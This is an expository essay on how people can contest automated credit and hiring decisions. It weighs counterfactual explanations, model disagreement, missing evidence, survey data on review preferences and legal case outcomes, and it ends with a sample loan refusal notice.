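If 88 of every 100 people with the applicant's true features repay their loans, refusing her was wrong on the evidence, even if she would have lost her job and defaulted. Conversely, a lender may be right on the evidence to refuse someone whose finances look hopeless, even if he would have won the lottery and repaid.

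Most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant usually has to persuade the lender, and appealing to the lender's own aims is a good way to do that. But she can't use those aims to argue that a requirement of 85 percent is too strict, or that the lender pursues them unfairly.

### What an explanation can prove

Many researchers expect people to find errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three such rules: very similar people should get the same decision, someone who is better off in one respect and equal in all others should not get a worse decision, and some facts should settle a case by themselves.

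All three rules have exceptions. A lender may approve an applicant of 18 and refuse a nearly identical one of 17, because the law treats them differently. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on the exceptions. It grants that the rule applies and then asks what follows when an explanation conflicts with it:

1. To have a refusal reversed, the applicant has to show that the decision about her was wrong.
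2. An explanation describes how the model treats cases close to hers.
3. If the explanation conflicts with a rule that really applies, the model is wrong about at least one of those cases, which may or may not be hers.
4. Nothing in the explanation shows which case it is wrong about.
5. Most models are wrong about some case close to almost anyone, so the conflict doesn't single out her decision.

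In one example from the German credit data, a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. It makes little sense to approve someone for asking to borrow slightly more. But if the two requests deserve the same answer, the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

The paper proves the general point with an artificial model that uses one feature, which ranges from 0 to 1. A person's true chance of repaying equals the feature, and the lender should approve anyone with a chance of at least 50 percent. The model's estimate is twice the feature up to 0.5, then wrongly falls back to zero.

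| Feature | True chance | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

The person at 0.20 learns that he would have been approved at 0.26, a change of only 0.06. His refusal was correct, although it seems arbitrary, and the model's mistake is approving people at 0.26. The person at 0.80 was wrongly refused, and she would also have been approved after a change of 0.06, to 0.74. She can point out that it is suspicious for a lower value of a helpful feature to get her approved. But without knowing the true chances, she can't rule out that the model overestimates them at 0.74.

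Feature attributions are even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. At a feature value of 0.60, a method such as LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true relationship is the reverse. But the model makes the right decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so this mismatch shows only that its estimates are inaccurate.

A refused applicant could learn more from a model's error rates than from its counterfactuals. The rates given for the German decision tree imply that it refused about 70 of the 200 people in the test data, and that 37 of those 70 were good risks. A refusal was therefore more likely to be wrong than right. Real lenders seldom have such figures for the people they refuse.

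### Evidence that would justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision: evidence that the lender's records are wrong about the person's features, that the model misjudges the person's true features, or that those features leave out something important.

An applicant has the strongest grounds to challenge a refusal when it was based on wrong data. If the model approves her when given the correct data, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. She needs to see what the lender recorded, which may include errors she would never suspect, such as a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. She also needs to know whether the error changed the decision. If her true utilisation had been 75 percent rather than 80, she would have scored 5.3 and the lender would have been right to refuse her. The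 paper therefore recommends letting people try a limited number of alternative inputs on the model.

A correction can also reveal errors that had helped her. If the lender's file had missed a fourth credit application, correcting both mistakes would give her 7.3 instead of 8.3, and she would still fall short.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could usually have trained many models that are about equally accurate, and which one it uses depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers used in training. These models can disagree about one person. The paper proves that

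chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that approve her, share that refuse her)

Suppose the lender trains 20 such models, and that 8 would approve the applicant and 12 would refuse her. Then 60 percent of the models are wrong if she deserves the loan and 40 percent are wrong if she doesn't, so at least 40 percent are wrong about her.

This is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks. The 40 percent is the chance that the lender's way of choosing a model leads to a mistake about her, not the chance that this refusal was a mistake. If she should not have got the loan, all 12 models that refused her are right. The disagreement shows that the result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it doesn't show what that person should decide. All 20 models could also agree and be wrong, for instance because they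 use the same bad data.

The number of models matters too. Suppose equally good models split evenly over an applicant, but the lender trains only two. Half the time the two will agree, and the lender will find no disagreement. On average, it would estimate the disagreement at 25 percent instead of 50. A lender that reports this figure should therefore use many models and pick them at random, without looking at the applicant's data first.

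The third kind of evidence is facts that the model didn't use. A student accused of cheating might submit drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant might show that most of her card debt is travel costs that her employer will refund next week. The paper proves that taking more facts into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker makes the best possible prediction both with and without them.

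A lender can rarely meet that condition. It has no model for the effect of a refund from an employer, so the applicant has to explain why the refund matters and somebody has to judge it. People also tend to send only evidence that helps them. If a reviewer accepts all of it and never asks what is missing, the lender may make more bad loans. The paper argues that hearing such evidence is most justified when the model predicts poorly or the person's case is uncertain.

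### Where counterfactuals still help

The logical argument shows that a surprising counterfactual doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong. Counterfactuals may still help someone contest a decision, as Wachter and colleagues expected, and Huang and Grote give two reasons why they sometimes can.

People need less evidence to get a decision reviewed than to get it reversed. The result of the request for 1,382 marks doesn't prove that the lender should have approved the smaller loan, but it is reason enough for the lender to look again. Freiesleben and colleagues apply the higher standard, asking whether the evidence justifies a reversal.

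Second, some counterfactuals reveal grounds for objection unrelated to accuracy. If an applicant would have got the loan had she been white, she can object even if the model predicts repayment well. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their argument doesn't count against using counterfactuals this way.

Finding the right counterfactual is hard. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but approve her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to test combinations of features as well as single features. Three sensitive features with one alternative each give 7 possible changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

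A counterfactual can also point a person to relevant facts that the model didn't take into account. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. Once he knows that the prediction depended on his diet, he can bring evidence of his disorder. But he has to know a good deal about iron to see that the disorder is relevant, so Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who can ask the right questions.

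Both papers propose letting the affected person choose what to test. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes making this a right. Someone who is refused would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the system, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application. The organisation would have to use the model version that made the decision. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. If she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and she can ask the employer to explain why.

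The employer might reply that the later date also changes how much experience she appears to have. Stewart would leave such disputes to an independent adjudicator, so Maria's test only gives her grounds for an appeal. The limit of 50 tests is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model. But an applicant who knew her own score could reconstruct the four-feature loan formula with only four tests, so a lender with a model that simple might as well publish it.

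### Reasons for the rule itself

A person may accept that the lender had the right data and applied its rule correctly, and still ask what justifies the rule. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an explanation of a credit score should include this justification. Górski compares the lender to a judge. The parties expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them to the result, not to describe the brain activity or passing moods behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency's score shouldn't be able to simply say that the agency decided.

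In the loan example, an explanation of the second-ranked reason would be that three recent credit applications took 3 points off the applicant's score. A justification would also give the lender's reason for counting applications, perhaps that customers who make many applications have defaulted more often. She could then reply that she had only asked three lenders for quotes on the same loan. The rule may be reasonable in general, but the lender's reason for it doesn't apply to her.

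Huang and Grote report that in 2022 Kate Vredenburgh based the right to an explanation on informed self-advocacy, and regarded the ability to contest decisions as central to it. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skilled service jobs after he scored badly on personality tests. He could use a counterfactual to show that he was denied an interview because of the tests. To win, he also had to argue that the tests measured his illness and that his illness was irrelevant to the work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs.

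Górski concludes that technical explanations alone amount to "regulatory fiction", and that formulas and weights are no use to consumers. That is mostly true of weights, but the applicant needs the figure of 4,000 euros to spot an out-of-date balance, and the cut-off to see how close she came. A lender could argue persuasively for its decision without giving either. Its justification may also have little to do with how it decided. Górski accepts this gap for judges, whose private intuitions may differ from their published reasons. A refused applicant has less protection than the parties in court, so the lender should justify the rule its model actually applies, rather than just offer the most respectable reason.

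One applicant can't be expected to settle whether a rule is acceptable for everyone. Huang and Grote treat this as a separate question. Developers and decision-makers have to show that the model is reliable and fair, and experts have to check. After interviewing 14 experts on public-sector AI, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) made similar distinctions in *Two Means to an End Goal*, between descriptive and normative explanation and between individual and collective challenges. A lender could justify each main reason in one sentence of its letter and tell the reader where to find the evidence. Groups with more time and expertise could then challenge the rule itself.

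### What people want from a review

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems, picking the one they would rather be judged by. The researchers varied the systems' features at random to measure how much each one mattered.

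| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from AI, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| A human decides among those who pass an AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
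| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent experts audit the system for bias | 6.8 |

People valued an explanation and an appeal separately, so offering one doesn't remove the demand for the other. They also valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants. If they had wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they would probably have valued them more when the system wrongly rejected three times as many people.

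Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value a fair procedure partly for its own sake. But participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in an organisation that made so many mistakes, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to spend time on an appeal or risk losing it, as real applicants would. The safest conclusion is that an employer can't expect applicants to give up the right to an appeal in return for a more accurate system.

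The strong preference for a human decision doesn't show that human review works. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendations they were supposed to check, or made the system less accurate when they intervened. They also cite a study of rejected borrowers, who cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Organisations often assume that their existing complaints procedures will work for automated decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examined submissions on AI policy and found that many called for human review, but few addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors would suit decisions made by algorithms. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) asks whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. In the loan example, it would if the lender reran the model on the old balance,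 because the score would again be 4.8. A human reviewer who looked only at the lender's file would also miss the mistake, because finding it requires the applicant's card statement.

### How often challenges succeed

Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits. Of the 120 that had ended, 102 succeeded, meaning they led to a judgment or formal finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

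Access to evidence made the largest difference. People who obtained at least some evidence of how the system had behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases. Those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11, and that success came from public outcry and political pressure. The quality of the organisation's explanation hardly mattered. In four cases, people received detailed explanations but no other evidence, and all four challenges failed.

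The 93 percent figure doesn't mean that an ordinary applicant has a 93 percent chance of success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and government agencies or well-funded groups brought 85 of the resolved cases. Stewart's way of sorting the cases also favours the result. A case counted as having partial evidence if the people bringing it could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50. People with strong cases can usually do that, so having evidence may partly reflect having a strong case. Stewart acknowledges that the figures don't show that access causes success.

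In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose software rejected older applicants. Stewart attributes the win to evidence from the results of many applicants. In 2016, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge use a risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, although Loomis could not check how the system had produced the score or compare himself with similar defendants.

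All these cases reached a court or a regulator, so they don't show how often a lender's own review team reverses a refusal, which would matter more to the applicant with the old card balance. A lender could publish that figure, along with how long reviews take and how many reversals result from wrong data. If its reviewers upheld every refusal, that would suggest either that the model is extremely accurate or that the reviews don't catch its errors.

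### What a notice has to contain

Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail. The person may not know the reasons, may be unable to check them, may have nowhere to complain, may face a reviewer with no clear standards, or may win without anything changing. A refusal letter can help most with the first three.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a proposal that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, submitted on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. Thornhill asks for reasons specific enough to investigate. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check, but if she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also wants organisations to explain separately what produced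 the system's output and why they acted on it.

For the loan applicant, a notice could look like this:

> We refused your loan on 3 March. Our scoring model gave you 4.8 points, and we approve applicants with 8 or more. No employee reviewed the result.
>
> We used these facts:
> - Card debt of 4,000 euros on a limit of 5,000 euros (from the credit bureau, balance dated 2 January)
> - Three credit applications since 3 September (from the credit bureau)
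> - Two years in your present job and an income of 2,400 euros a month (from your application form)
>
> The main reason was your card debt. Our past customers who used most of their card limit missed more payments than those who used less. We would have approved you if your card debt had been 2,400 euros or less and everything else had been the same.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, or if we should know something else, you can write to our review team by 2 April and enclose any proof. You can also ask us to test other figures. A reviewer who took no part in this decision will reply within 14 days and can approve the loan.

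The date of the balance may be the most useful detail. The applicant might not remember what she owed on 3 March, but she can see that the lender used a figure two months old. The source of the balance matters because she also needs to correct it at the bureau, or the next lender will make the same mistake. If an employee looked at the score, the letter should give the employee's reasons too, since he or she could have misjudged something that the model got right.

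The letter still wouldn't reveal a secret rule against people born abroad, and she could miss an error she can't check, such as a wrong cut-off. The letter is also longer than most refusal letters, so the lender should test whether people find the facts and the deadline.

After that, the result depends on the reviewer. In this case the reviewer should compare the card statement with the file, enter 45 percent, confirm the score of 8.3 and approve the loan. If the applicant brings something the model can't process, such as proof that her employer will refund the debt, the reviewer needs written standards for how much weight to give it. Thornhill's proposal would also require that what the reviewer considered be recorded at the time, and that the applicant be protected from avoidable harm during the review. For a loan, that could mean keeping the original interest rate available until she has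 an answer.
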